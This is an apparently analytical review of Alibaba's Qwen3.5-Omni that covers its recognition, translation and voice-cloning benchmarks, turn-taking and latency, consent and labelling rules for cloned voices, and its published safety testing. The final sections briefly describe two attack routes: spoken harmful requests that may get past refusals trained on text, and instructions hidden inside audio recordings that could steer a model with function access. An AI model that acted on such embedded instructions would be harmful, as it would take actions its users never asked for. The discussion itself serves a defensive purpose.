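| Chinese | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| English | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Latvian | 6.7 | 17.8 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Hindi | 9.7 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 12.0 |
| Tajik | 10.0 | 41.1 | 20.4 | 20.2 |
| Malayalam | 18.8 | 27.0 | 18.3 | 33.5 |
| Urdu | about 20.5 | 31.9 | 25.2 | 19.7 |
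| Average of 60 languages | 6.6 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 10.4 |

The Urdu figure for Plus is an estimate based on the average for all 60 languages and the scores for the other 59.

Plus has an error rate below 5% in 31 of the 60 languages, including most of the large European and East Asian ones, and an error rate of 10% or more in 16. The 113 languages include both Italian, where a user will rarely notice a mistake, and Malayalam, where a speaker can expect nearly one word in five to be wrong.

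Plus makes fewer errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro in 42 languages, ties in Belarusian and makes more in 17. The 42 wins and the tie are probably the 43 recognition results in Alibaba's count of 215. But GPT-4o-Transcribe beats Plus in Chinese and Urdu, so at least two of the 43 are not the best even in the team's own table.

The lead over Gemini also depends heavily on a few languages. Tajik, Asturian, Bengali, Urdu and Cantonese account for about 70% of the difference between the two averages. In other languages, Plus is often ahead by less than a point, as in German (2.0 against 2.7) and Spanish (2.2 against 2.5). Gemini leads most clearly in Hindi, Persian and Latvian.

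Flash is much weaker than Plus in less common languages. Its error rate is within a point of Plus's in Italian, Chinese and Hindi, but more than twice as high in Latvian and four times as high in Tajik.

Plus did better than the previous model, Qwen3-Omni, on most speech recognition tests. On Fleurs, the average error rate over Qwen3-Omni's 19 languages fell from 5.33% to about 3.8%. However, the error rate rose from 2.72% to 3.2% in English and from 2.20% to 2.9% in Chinese. The team does not comment on these increases. A change in how the team scored Fleurs is a more likely cause than a real decline, because Plus does better than Qwen3-Omni on the other English and Chinese tests that both reports include.

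### Chinese recordings

Gemini's results are far worse on several datasets of Chinese speech and singing:

| Dataset | Material | Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| KeSpeech | Mandarin and its regional varieties | 3.46 | 23.67 |
| Common Voice 15, Mandarin | Sentences read by volunteers | 3.46 | 8.59 |
| Common Voice 15, Cantonese | Sentences read by volunteers | 1.95 | 13.40 |
| WenetSpeech, internet | Recordings from the internet | 4.30 | 11.53 |
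| WenetSpeech, meetings | Recorded meetings | 5.84 | 14.21 |
| MIR-1K | Singing | 4.56 | 8.76 |
| Opencpop | Singing | 1.49 | 6.83 |

On KeSpeech, Gemini gets almost one character in four wrong, while Plus gets about one in 29. This is the best evidence for the claim that Qwen3.5-Omni understands Chinese dialects, although the team gives a single score for the whole set, not broken down by variety.

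Plus may have had an advantage on these tests. Some of the datasets include training recordings made in the same way as the test recordings, so a model trained on them would be familiar with the material. The team does not say whether it used them. Scores can also vary widely between datasets. Gemini's error rate for Cantonese is 13.40% on Common Voice but 6.3% on Fleurs. The Decoder quoted the larger Cantonese gap, from Common Voice, directly after the overall Fleurs score without naming Common Voice.

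Plus also beats Gemini on three other sets of English recordings, though Gemini leads in English on Fleurs. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, Plus has error rates of 1.11% on the easier part and 2.23% on the harder one, against 3.36% and 4.41% for Gemini. On Common Voice in English, Plus has an error rate of 4.83%, against 8.73% for Gemini.

### Translating speech into text

To test translation, the team played Fleurs recordings to the models and asked for written translations. It scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. A good translation that uses different words can score low. Plus gets 65.4 from English into Thai and 13.7 into Azerbaijani, but scores are hard to compare across target languages, so the gap is not a reliable measure of the difference in quality.

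| Direction | Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| From English | 33.8 | 31.8 |
| From Chinese | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| Into English | 37.0 | 37.4 |
| Into Chinese | 38.9 | 39.4 |

Plus leads in translating speech from English or Chinese, and Gemini leads slightly in translating speech into either language. The technical report's main comparison combines both directions, which puts Plus ahead overall by 32.8 to 32.1. In the appendix, the team acknowledges Gemini's "slight edge" in translating into Chinese but not its lead in translating into English.

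Plus scores higher than Gemini in 56 of 58 languages when translating from Chinese, but in only 21 when translating into Chinese. Gemini's average lead into Chinese is 0.5 points, and it would be about 0.8 without Cantonese, where Plus scores 36.8 and Gemini 21.2.

These scores also help to interpret the recognition results, since a model has to understand a sentence to translate it well.

| Language | Recognition errors, Plus | Recognition errors, Gemini | Into English, Plus | Into English, Gemini |
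|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 9.4 | 9.9 | 35.0 | 42.6 |
| Gujarati | 13.9 | 14.8 | 33.4 | 40.3 |
| Kannada | 16.0 | 16.3 | 26.4 | 33.1 |
| Hindi | 9.7 | 4.5 | 38.8 | 39.3 |
| Arabic | 11.7 | 9.2 | 42.9 | 42.1 |
| Persian | 12.0 | 8.9 | 40.2 | 38.0 |

In Swahili, Gujarati and Kannada, Plus transcribes speech slightly more accurately than Gemini but is much worse at translating it. It has probably learned how these languages sound and are written better than it has learned what their words mean. A Swahili speaker may therefore get a better transcript from Plus, but not necessarily a better answer.

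In Hindi, Arabic and Persian, by contrast, Plus makes more recognition errors than Gemini, and twice as many in Hindi, but its translations score about as well or better. Many of the errors may therefore be differences in spelling or word boundaries, which count as mistakes but have little effect on the meaning.

### How a recogniser scores a synthetic voice

For synthetic speech, the word error rate compares a speech recogniser's transcript of the audio with the script. The test is easy to run and repeat, but the result includes the recogniser's mistakes as well as those in the speech.

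If a voice reads "Dr. Lund lives at 12 Mill Road" perfectly and the recogniser writes "Doctor Lund lives at twelve Mill Road", that counts as two errors in seven words, or 29%, unless the researchers first convert both texts to the same format. The error rate can also stay at zero when the voice stresses a word wrongly or has a heavy accent, because the recogniser may still identify the right word from context. The score also doesn't measure whether the voice sounds natural or pauses in sensible places.

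The main multilingual test comes from the Chinese company MiniMax, whose paper *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) used OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper-large-v3 to score every language except Chinese. The recogniser affects the results most in languages it handles badly. *Voxtral* (2025), a paper on speech models, lists its error rates on human recordings from Fleurs as 2.71% in Italian, 15.44% in Arabic and 28.87% in Hindi. In MiniMax's test, three systems score between 5.8% and 7.0% in Hindi. Whisper makes so many errors in Hindi that those differences may depend more on which words it gets wrong than on which voice is clearest.

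### The lowest error in 22 of 29 languages

The Qwen team says Plus had the lowest error rate in 22 of 29 languages when speaking in voices copied from short samples. This total combines two tests that compared Plus with different competing models.

On MiniMax's test, the team compared Plus with MiniMax and the American company ElevenLabs in 20 languages. Plus beat both in 13, including Chinese, English, German, French and Russian. It lost to at least one of them in Arabic, Vietnamese, Turkish, Polish, Hindi, Dutch and Czech. Its average error rate was 1.87%, compared with 2.52% for MiniMax. It also improved on Qwen3-Omni in all ten languages that the older model could speak.

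Some of the 13 wins are tiny. The test has 100 utterances per language, according to the *dots.tts Technical Report*, so the margin in Japanese (3.479% against MiniMax's 3.519%) is probably about one character. *dots.tts* also gives the same figures for MiniMax and ElevenLabs in Thai and Vietnamese, which suggests that both teams copied the rivals' scores from earlier work instead of testing the systems again. ElevenLabs has an English error rate of 2.339% in the Qwen3-Omni report and 0.756% in the new one, but Plus beats both figures with 0.631%.

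The other nine wins come from the team's own test, in which Plus had no commercial competitor. The team compared Plus with recordings of people reading the same sentences, and the recordings had higher error rates in all nine languages. The second and third columns below show this comparison. The last two columns come from a different test, with fixed voices.

| Language | Plus, copied voice | Human recording | Plus, fixed voice | Best competitor, fixed voice |
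|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 14.8 | 17.8 | 14.9 | 13.0 (ElevenLabs) |
| Tagalog | 5.2 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 5.4 (GPT-Audio) |
| Swedish | 3.8 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.8 (MiniMax) |
| Danish | 3.6 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 2.6 (ElevenLabs) |
| Hebrew | 7.9 | 16.2 | 7.7 | 4.5 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Icelandic | 10.2 | 11.5 | 10.3 | 6.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Malay | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 3.4 (GPT-Audio) |
| Norwegian | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 3.4 (GPT-Audio) |
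| Persian | 11.1 | 14.5 | 12.1 | 12.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

GPT-4o-Transcribe, which the team used to measure errors, probably mistranscribed the people in the Hebrew recordings. Their error rate of 16.2% would otherwise mean that they had misread about every sixth word. In the recognition test, the same program had an error rate of 19.4% on Hebrew recordings from Fleurs, the dataset on which the team based its own test. Plus's lower error rate therefore does not mean that it speaks Hebrew twice as well as the people in the recordings.

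Synthetic speech is easier to transcribe because it usually has no background noise and keeps to a steady pace and a standard pronunciation, while human recordings vary in accent, speed and microphone. A synthetic voice can therefore have a lower error rate than a human recording even if listeners would prefer the person. OpenAI's GPT-Audio and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also have lower error rates than the human recordings in all nine languages, so this result is not unique to Plus.

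### Fixed voices

The fixed-voice test offers a better comparison with competitors because it covers four other commercial systems in all 29 languages. The team had trained Plus further on one speaker's voice and accessed the other systems through their APIs in March 2026. Plus had the lowest error rate in 10 languages, ElevenLabs in eight, MiniMax in five, Gemini in four and GPT-Audio in two. In Chinese, the error rate was 0.785% for Plus and 0.786% for MiniMax.

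Plus led the five systems in only two of the nine languages in which it had beaten the human recordings, Tagalog and Persian. Its error rate was almost three times that of ElevenLabs in Danish, and the highest of the five in Russian, Czech and Swedish.

Plus, GPT-Audio and Gemini all average about 3.9% over the 29 languages, while MiniMax averages 5.1%. Plus does better than GPT-Audio and Gemini on the 20 languages of MiniMax's test, at 2.1% against about 2.7% for each, but worse on the other nine, at 7.8% against 6.7% for GPT-Audio and 6.6% for Gemini.

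Results on other tests are also mixed. On Seed-TTS, a common test of reading short texts in a copied voice, Plus has the lowest error rate of 13 systems in English but comes third in Chinese at 0.99%, behind MiniMax at 0.83% and Alibaba's own specialised speech generator CosyVoice 3 at 0.71%. On a harder set of texts in the launch chart, The Decoder reported error rates of 6.24% for Plus, 8.19% for GPT-Audio, 8.62% for MiniMax and 27.70% for ElevenLabs.

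### Did ElevenLabs support Thai, Vietnamese and Hebrew?

ElevenLabs had very high error rates in the fixed-voice test, at 114.8% in Thai, 102.0% in Hebrew and 82.8% in Vietnamese. On MiniMax's test, its error rate was about 73% in both Thai and Vietnamese. The team used ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2, which had error rates of only 0.5% in Spanish and 0.7% in Polish, so the model was clearly working.

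*MiniMax-Speech* suggests that Multilingual v2 performs poorly in languages with complex tones or unusual sounds. Hebrew has no tones, so they can't explain its result. Most likely, the Qwen team tested the model on the three languages even though ElevenLabs never built it to speak them. The technical report does not say whether the team checked which languages the model supports.

Leaving these results out would not change the number of languages in which Plus leads, because Plus also beats the other systems in Thai and loses to at least one of them in Vietnamese and Hebrew. But it would lower ElevenLabs' average error rate considerably. Over the 20 languages of MiniMax's test, ElevenLabs' fixed voice averages 12.6%, six times the rate of Plus. Without Thai and Vietnamese, ElevenLabs averages 3.0% and Plus 2.2%.

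## Interruption, voice control and delay in live conversation

In a live conversation, a voice assistant has to determine when the user has finished speaking, and whether to stop when the user makes a sound during its answer. The simplest method is voice activity detection (VAD), which checks whether the microphone is picking up speech. If VAD detects speech during an answer, the assistant stops, then replies once the user has been silent for long enough.

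With semantic interruption, the assistant also considers what the sound means. It stops if the user seems to want a turn to speak, but keeps talking through noises and backchannels, the "mm-hmms" that show someone is listening. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* lists this among the model's new abilities and attributes it to "native turn-taking intent recognition". The Qwen team doesn't explain how this recognition works, or whether the Thinker or a separate detector makes the decision.

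Qwen3.5-Omni's live API works in turns. A detector monitors the audio throughout, but the model starts its answer only after the server has closed the user's turn. A full-duplex model, by contrast, processes incoming sound continuously, even while it is speaking, and can start or stop at any moment. *TurnBench* (2026), a benchmark for turn-taking, points out that such models have no separate turn detector whose decisions researchers could inspect.

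A model that listens continuously can still speak at the wrong time. *D2* (2026) presents a method for making turn-based models full-duplex and applies it to Qwen3-Omni. The converted model responded to 99.5% of interruptions and started speaking about half a second after the user finished. But it also started speaking during about four in five of users' short mid-sentence pauses.

### Four hard cases

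The table shows how the two kinds of detector should behave in principle if the user makes a sound during an answer. These are not test results.

| Sound | Best response | Acoustic detector | Semantic detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cough | Carry on | Stops if the cough resembles speech | Carries on |
| "Uh-huh" | Usually carry on | Stops | Carries on |
| "Dinner's at seven", to someone else | Carry on | Stops | May stop, because the sentence has a clear meaning |
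| "Wait, no" | Stop | Stops | Stops once it has heard enough to recognise the words |

A developer can lower an acoustic detector's sensitivity so that it ignores more coughs, but quiet users then have to speak up. This doesn't help with "uh-huh", which is real speech. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) tested agents built with two common toolkits, Pipecat and LiveKit, in their default settings. When the other speaker said "ajá" ("uh-huh"), the Pipecat agents stopped 26 out of 28 times and took a median of 2.1 seconds to speak again. The LiveKit agents stopped 21 out of 22 times and took a median of 3.3 seconds. In five calls, the agents registered an agreement right after the "ajá". OpenAI's GPT-Live never did this. It also stopped less often, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple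 tests. But it was the slowest to stop for real interruptions, at a median of 1.2 seconds against 0.3 for Pipecat.

If the assistant asks "Shall I book it?" and the user says "uh-huh", a detector that discards the sound as filler leaves the user waiting. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Audio-Realtime WebSocket access* describes a semantic mode in Qwen-Audio, Alibaba's separate family of voice models, in which "嗯" and "啊" neither start a turn nor interrupt. But "嗯" is also a common way to say yes in Chinese, so the detector needs to take the assistant's last question into account.

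To handle the remark about dinner, the detector has to work out whom the user is addressing. Alibaba's description of semantic interruption mentions only filler sounds and background noise. Developers using a semantic mode called "smart_turn" can supply up to five recordings of the user's voice. These could help the system ignore other people in the room, but wouldn't help it ignore a remark the user makes to one of them.

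People often pause before correcting themselves, as in "Book a table for six... wait, no, seven." An assistant that replies quickly may treat the pause as the end of the request and start booking. *IndicFDB* (2026) found a trade-off between response speed and correct handling of pauses in seven voice systems that it tested in Indian languages and English. Every combination of system and language with a typical response time under one second handled at most about 90% of pauses correctly. The combinations that handled more than 99% correctly took at least 1.1 seconds to respond.

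### What developers can configure

At launch, Alibaba's documentation did not fully match its announcement. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Omni-Realtime*, a guide dated 31 March 2026, advertised semantic interruption but told developers to set the detector to "server_vad", the acoustic type. Alibaba Cloud's *Client Events*, the API reference of the same date, listed no other type. The service may have filtered out filler sounds with that setting, but developers could not select a semantic mode. By May, Qwen Cloud had added a semantic mode, "semantic_vad", to its documentation.

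Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Omni-Realtime client events*, the current reference, describes these options for Qwen3.5-Omni:

| Setting | Effect | Default and range |
|---|---|---|
| "server_vad" | Detects the end of speech from the sound alone | Default type |
| "semantic_vad" | Also considers meaning, and filters out backchannels and background noise | Optional |
| No detector | The app decides when a turn ends, for example when the user releases a button | Optional |
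| Threshold | Sets how clear and loud speech must be | 0.5, from −1 to 1 |
| Silence | Sets how long the server waits before the model answers | 800 ms, from 200 to 6,000 |
| Idle timeout | Makes the model speak up if the user stays silent | 5 to 30 seconds, with "server_vad" only |

Because "server_vad" is still the default, users probably don't get semantic interruption unless the developer of their app has turned it on. For the newer Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, Alibaba has added a customer service mode that reacts to speech more readily than "semantic_vad" but still ignores noise. This suggests the model sometimes keeps talking under "semantic_vad" when people want to interrupt.

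The app also has to stop its own playback. With one conversation running, Flash generates speech more than five times as fast as it plays, so several seconds of unplayed sound can build up on the user's device. Unless the app discards this sound, the assistant will keep talking after the server has stopped generating. Alibaba's example Java program includes a function that does this. If the user listens through loudspeakers, the microphone may also pick up the assistant's voice. Alibaba Cloud's *Java SDK*, a guide from two weeks before the release, recommended headphones so that the echo would not trigger an interruption.

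### Changing the voice by asking

Users can tell Qwen3.5-Omni to "speak faster", "speak louder" or "speak cheerfully" during a conversation. In a chain of separate programs, the developer would have to recognise such a request and change a setting in the speech synthesiser. Qwen3.5-Omni's Talker can follow the request itself because it has access to the conversation. Users can also combine instructions, such as asking for a calm voice that speeds up towards the end of a story.

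The current API reference has no numeric setting for speed or volume, so a developer who wants speech exactly 20% faster can only ask for it in words, which is imprecise. The Qwen team has not published a score for how well the model follows these requests. Researchers could measure loudness and words per minute before and after an instruction, and check whether the change lasts into the next answer. *InteractionBench* (2026), a benchmark for live voice systems, includes tests of whispering and volume control.

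### Searching the web and calling functions

The model can search the web for information it doesn't have, such as tomorrow's weather. Web search is off by default. If the developer enables it, the model decides whether a question requires a search. The developer can also have the service return a list of the sources it found.

Function calls let the model use the developer's own software. The developer gives the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the information it needs. Suppose a hotel offers a function for changing bookings, and a guest says, "Can I stay until Sunday?" The conversation then goes through these steps:

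1. The model compares the request with the descriptions and decides whether to call a function. If it doesn't know the booking number, it should ask for it first.
2. It writes a call containing the function's name, the booking number and the new date.
3. The hotel's program receives the call, changes the booking and sends back the result.
4. The program asks the model to continue, and the model tells the guest whether the change succeeded.

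The model only writes the function call, and the hotel's program changes the booking, so the program can check the call or ask for confirmation first. This matters if the guest says "wait, no" after the model has written the call, because stopping the speech doesn't undo the booking.

The live API does not allow web search and function calls at the same time. A hotel assistant that makes bookings through function calls therefore can't also look up museum opening hours with Alibaba's built-in search. The app would have to switch between the two, or the developer would have to provide a search function. The API reference from launch listed web search but no function calls, so Alibaba seems to have added function calls to the live service's documentation later.

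### How long the user waits

The technical report gives the time from the end of the input to the first playable sound, in milliseconds:

| Model and input | 1 conversation | 4 at once | 8 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, audio | 235 | 298 | 352 |
| Flash, video | 426 | 891 | 1,625 |
| Plus, audio | 435 | 619 | 955 |
| Plus, video | 651 | 1,515 | 1,980 |

Like Qwen3-Omni's figures, these values for Alibaba's internal servers are theoretical and exclude network time. The team warns against comparing Flash strictly with Plus, because it gave them different computing resources. The delay for video roughly triples for Plus and nearly quadruples for Flash when simultaneous conversations increase from one to eight, although the team says the model "maintains stable latency" as traffic grows.

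Flash is no faster than Qwen3-Omni in a single audio conversation, where Qwen3-Omni's delay is 234 milliseconds, but it is faster when handling several at once. With four audio conversations, Flash's delay is 298 milliseconds and Qwen3-Omni's is 728, according to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*. Some of this improvement could come from different hardware.

The report also breaks the delay into parts, but they don't account for all of it. For an audio question to Plus, the Thinker takes 162 milliseconds to produce its first text token, the Talker takes 54 to produce its first speech, and the conversion to sound takes about 4, which makes about 220 of the 435 milliseconds. The team says the parts don't simply add up because the Talker handles text and speech in one stream. In audio conversations with Flash, the unexplained remainder is about 17 times as long as the Thinker needs for one text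 token, at all three levels of traffic. For Plus, it is 12 to 18 times as long. This may be because the Talker waits for a dozen or more text tokens before it speaks.

Flash's 235-millisecond delay is counted from when the model has received the whole question, so it excludes the time the server takes to decide that the user has finished. By default, the server waits for 800 milliseconds of silence. The user therefore hears nothing for at least 1,035 milliseconds with Flash and 1,235 with Plus, plus network time, whereas people typically leave a gap of about 200 milliseconds between turns. A developer can cut the server's wait to 200 milliseconds, but the assistant would then interrupt anyone who hesitates for a quarter of a second. People avoid this problem by predicting when the other person will finish.

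Web searches and function calls add further delay, because the model needs the result before it can answer. Alibaba recommends sending one picture per second in video conversations, so the latest picture may be up to a second old when the user finishes a question.

### Outside tests of live conversation

The Qwen team published no turn-taking score for Qwen3.5-Omni. VoiceBench and the other dialogue tests in its report measure the quality of answers, not when the model starts or stops speaking. Full-Duplex-Bench is a suitable test. According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), its second version covers user interruptions, backchannels, background speech and conversations with other people. Alibaba used it for a later voice model. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) reports that this model responded to 84.5% of interruptions and continued its previous answer in 13% of cases.

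Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* has no Full-Duplex-Bench score for Plus or Flash either, though it gives 72.7% for the older Qwen3-Omni-Flash and 98.4% for Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime-Plus. It does have other results for the live versions:

| Model | First sound | Spoken reasoning questions | Completed tasks | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 0.79 s | 59.0% | 29.5% | 816 |
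| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus-Realtime | 2.64 s | 98.7% | 62.7% | 846 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime-Plus | 1.54 s | 99.2% | 87.4% | 844 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.81 s | 81.4% | 87.9% | 1,000 |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 0.39 s | 98.3% | 90.8% | 949 |

Plus took six times Alibaba's theoretical figure to start speaking. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* defines the delay as an average over the reasoning questions, but doesn't specify the network conditions or turn-detection settings. Flash's 0.79-second delay can't include the full default wait of 800 milliseconds of silence, which is longer. In an app with default settings, the delay could therefore be longer than the times in the table.

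The last two columns come from live calls. Paid participants carried out the same task, such as booking a dental appointment, with two anonymous models and chose the one they preferred. A task that required a function call counted as completed only if the model made the right final call with the right details. Flash failed more than two thirds of these tasks and Plus more than a third, although Plus answered almost all the reasoning questions correctly. A model that can reason about a spoken question evidently may still fail to carry out a request over several turns.

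The preference scores imply that participants would choose Plus over GPT-Realtime-1.5 about 29% of the time, and Flash about 26%. People generally preferred faster models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026). But a slow start can't explain why Flash scores much lower than GPT-Realtime-1.5, because the two start speaking about equally quickly. Flash and Plus were practically tied in Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* from September, at 797 and 799, and Flash's speed may have made up for its weaker answers.

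## Voice cloning and published safety testing

Alibaba Cloud lists 55 preset voices for Qwen3.5-Omni, which any customer can select by name. With zero-shot voice cloning, the customer uploads a short recording of a person and the model speaks in that person's voice. "Zero-shot" means that the model gets no further training on the speaker and uses only the recording.

The Qwen team can also adapt the model to a speaker by training it further on recordings of that person, as it did for the fixed voice in its comparison of 29 languages. This changes the model's weights, so customers can't do it themselves.

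### How the Talker copies a voice

Many speech generators represent a speaker with a single vector, a fixed set of numbers called a speaker embedding. A separate network compresses a sample of the speaker's voice into this vector, which the generator then uses for every sentence. The vector can capture the general sound of a voice, but few details such as how the speaker draws out the end of a question.

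Qwen3.5-Omni instead puts the sample into the Talker's system prompt, according to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*. The audio tokenizer turns the recording into the same kind of layered codes that the Talker produces for speech. The prompt can also contain a written description of the voice. The Talker then predicts codes that fit the ones in the prompt, much as a language model continues a text in the style of its opening. If the model uses 16 codebooks, as Qwen3-Omni does, a 15-second sample takes up about 188 frames, or 3,000 codes.

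The team says this gives much finer control than a speaker embedding but published no comparison of the two methods. The codes may also preserve faults in the recording, such as background noise.

For customers, cloning takes two steps, which Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen Voice Cloning API Reference* describes. The customer uploads a sample and receives the name of a stored voice, then supplies that name when starting a conversation. A voice created for Plus does not work with Flash, or the other way round. In April 2026, Alibaba set these conditions:

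| Item | Condition |
|---|---|
| Length of sample | 10 to 20 seconds recommended, 60 at most |
| Speech | At least 3 seconds of continuous, clear speech |
| Sound quality | No music, noise, singing or other voices |
| Language of sample | The 29 languages the model speaks, and ten Chinese dialects |
| Price | $0.01 per voice, after a free quota of 1,000 |
| Number of voices | 1,000 per account |
| Unused voices | Alibaba deletes them after a year |

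At that time, cloned voices worked only with the live versions of Plus and Flash. A later Chinese edition, Alibaba Cloud's *声音复刻API参考*, also lists the non-live versions. Alibaba Cloud now also offers cloning with the live version of the newer Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash.

### How close the copy is

To compare a cloned voice with the original, researchers run both recordings through a network trained to tell speakers apart. The network produces a vector for each recording, and the researchers calculate the cosine of the angle between the two:

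similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. If each vector had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) would have a similarity of 1, because only the direction counts.

A similarity of 0.833 therefore doesn't mean that two voices are 83.3% alike or that the copy would fool 83.3% of listeners. Even two genuine recordings of one person usually score below 1, because the microphone, room and speaker's mood differ.

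The team measured similarity in the 20 languages of MiniMax's test. These are some of the results:

| Language | Plus | MiniMax | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.833 | 0.756 | 0.613 |
| French | 0.730 | 0.628 | 0.535 |
| Chinese | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.677 |
| Korean | 0.747 | 0.776 | 0.700 |
| Hindi | 0.797 | 0.818 | 0.730 |
| Average of 20 languages | 0.785 | 0.763 | 0.653 |

Plus has the highest similarity in 15 languages and MiniMax in the other five (Hindi, Korean, Portuguese, Thai and Turkish). ElevenLabs comes last in all 20. Plus's lead over MiniMax averages 0.02, and its lead in English is larger than in any other language except French and Italian.

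The team does not name the network it used to compare the voices. It apparently copied its competitors' error rates from earlier work. If it also copied their similarity scores, the comparison is valid only if both sets of scores came from the same network.

On the team's own test of nine more languages, similarity ranges from 0.760 in Hebrew to 0.870 in Tagalog. The team gives no scores for competitors or for pairs of genuine recordings, so these results are hard to interpret. It also reports no test in which listeners judged whether a clone was the real person.

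### Cloning across languages

The model can also use a cloned voice to speak a language that is not in the sample. For example, a lecturer could upload a recording in Korean and get an English version of a talk in the same voice. The team tested this in all 12 directions between Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean. The table shows the average error rate in percent for each target language, counting words in English and characters in the others.

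| Target language | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Qwen3-Omni | CosyVoice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| English | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Japanese | 4.4 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| Korean | 4.3 | 5.4 | 9.4 |

The team says that Plus has the lowest error rate in 10 of the 12 directions, but its own figures show 11. The exception is Japanese to Chinese, where Plus's error rate is 3.55% and CosyVoice 3's is 3.05%.

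The team highlights Chinese to Korean, where Plus has an error rate of 4.03% and CosyVoice 3 has 14.4%, a reduction of about 72%. But Qwen3-Omni had already reached 5.13%, so most of this improvement came with the previous model. CosyVoice 3 also does unusually badly in this direction, since its error rates into Korean are 5.87% from English and 7.92% from Japanese.

These error rates don't measure whether the clone still sounds like the speaker in the new language. The comparison also includes only Alibaba's own systems, so it can't show how Plus performs against other companies' products.

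### Consent

Alibaba leaves it to customers to obtain the speaker's consent. The API reference makes them "responsible for the ownership and legal use of the voice" and refers them to the service agreement. The request that creates a voice has no field for proof of consent.

The customer can submit a transcript with the sample, and the server rejects the recording if the two differ too much. Because the customer currently supplies the transcript, a match isn't evidence that the speaker consented. Alibaba could turn this into a consent check by asking the speaker to read a randomly chosen sentence, which would be difficult for someone who only had an old recording.

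Alibaba's terms are more specific for some other services. Users in free trials on Alibaba Cloud's model platform may clone only their own voices, and only to try out the feature. Alibaba Cloud says it deletes the original recording afterwards. Its document *Custom Voice*, which covers a call-centre service based on CosyVoice, requires explicit consent from the person recorded and excludes celebrities' voices. It cites China's Personal Information Protection Law, which may also apply to Qwen3.5-Omni's customers even though the API reference doesn't mention it. None of these documents describes how Alibaba checks that the speaker has agreed.

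Alibaba blocks cloning if the speaker in the voice sample says something political, pornographic or violent. This filter would not stop someone from uploading a harmless sentence and using the cloned voice to say something else.

### Labels and watermarks

Chinese regulators had to deal with a prominent case of misuse, in which videos imitating the voice of Lei Jun, the founder of the electronics company Xiaomi, received more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. The fake Lei complained about traffic jams and holiday schedules, and some videos included vulgar insults.

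Since 1 September 2025, China has required companies to label synthetic media. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) contains an English translation of the rules. For synthetic speech, the main provisions are:

| Provision | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Label that people notice | A spoken notice or a rhythmic sound in the audio, or a clear notice in the app |
| Hidden label | The provider's name or code and a reference number in the file's metadata |
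| Watermark | Encouraged but not compulsory |
| Exception | Providers may supply audio without a noticeable label on request, if their agreement explains the user's duties and they keep logs for at least six months |
| Tampering | Nobody may maliciously remove, alter or hide a label |

A mandatory national standard specifies the format of the labels, as Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) explains. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that companies including DeepSeek and the video platform Douyin responded with measures such as watermarks, disclaimers and detection tools.

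Labels hidden in a file's metadata are a poor fit for an API that returns sound rather than a file. In Alibaba's example programs, the service sends back raw sound samples, and the customer's program writes them to an audio file. Any metadata label would have to come from the customer's program, and the examples don't add one. A watermark could avoid this problem because it is part of the sound itself, but neither the API reference for Qwen3.5-Omni nor *Voice cloning*, Alibaba Cloud's guide to cloning with its other speech models, mentions one.

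Social media platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files and label synthetic content. If a file has no hidden label and the user doesn't declare it, the platform has to look for other signs that the content is synthetic. A phone call doesn't go through such a platform, and the person at the other end has no app that could show a notice.

The rules also may not cover every customer. They build on the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), which apply to services in mainland China. Alibaba also offers cloning from Singapore, and a developer using that service may have no users in China.

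### What Alibaba has published about safety

The technical report has no section on safety evaluation, misuse or red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model cause harm). Its account of the Thinker's training does not mention rewards for refusing harmful requests.

VoiceBench, one of the dialogue tests the team ran, includes harmful requests that a model should refuse. But the team gives only an overall score, which also covers general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, so readers can't tell how often the model refused.

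Alibaba may have done safety tests without publishing them. China's labelling rules require providers to include information about their labels in safety assessments and algorithm filings. But customers can't learn which tests the model failed from an assessment submitted to a regulator.

Sound adds ways for a model to fail that text-only safety tests would miss. For example, Qwen3.5-Omni might refuse a typed harmful request but comply with the same request spoken aloud. The team trained the model to answer spoken questions more like typed ones, but doesn't say whether it checked that the model refuses harmful requests as reliably in speech as in text.

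Recordings can also contain instructions. If a user asks for a summary of a meeting and someone in the recording says "send this file to everyone", the model should report the remark and not act on it. A mistake would matter more in an app that lets the model call functions.

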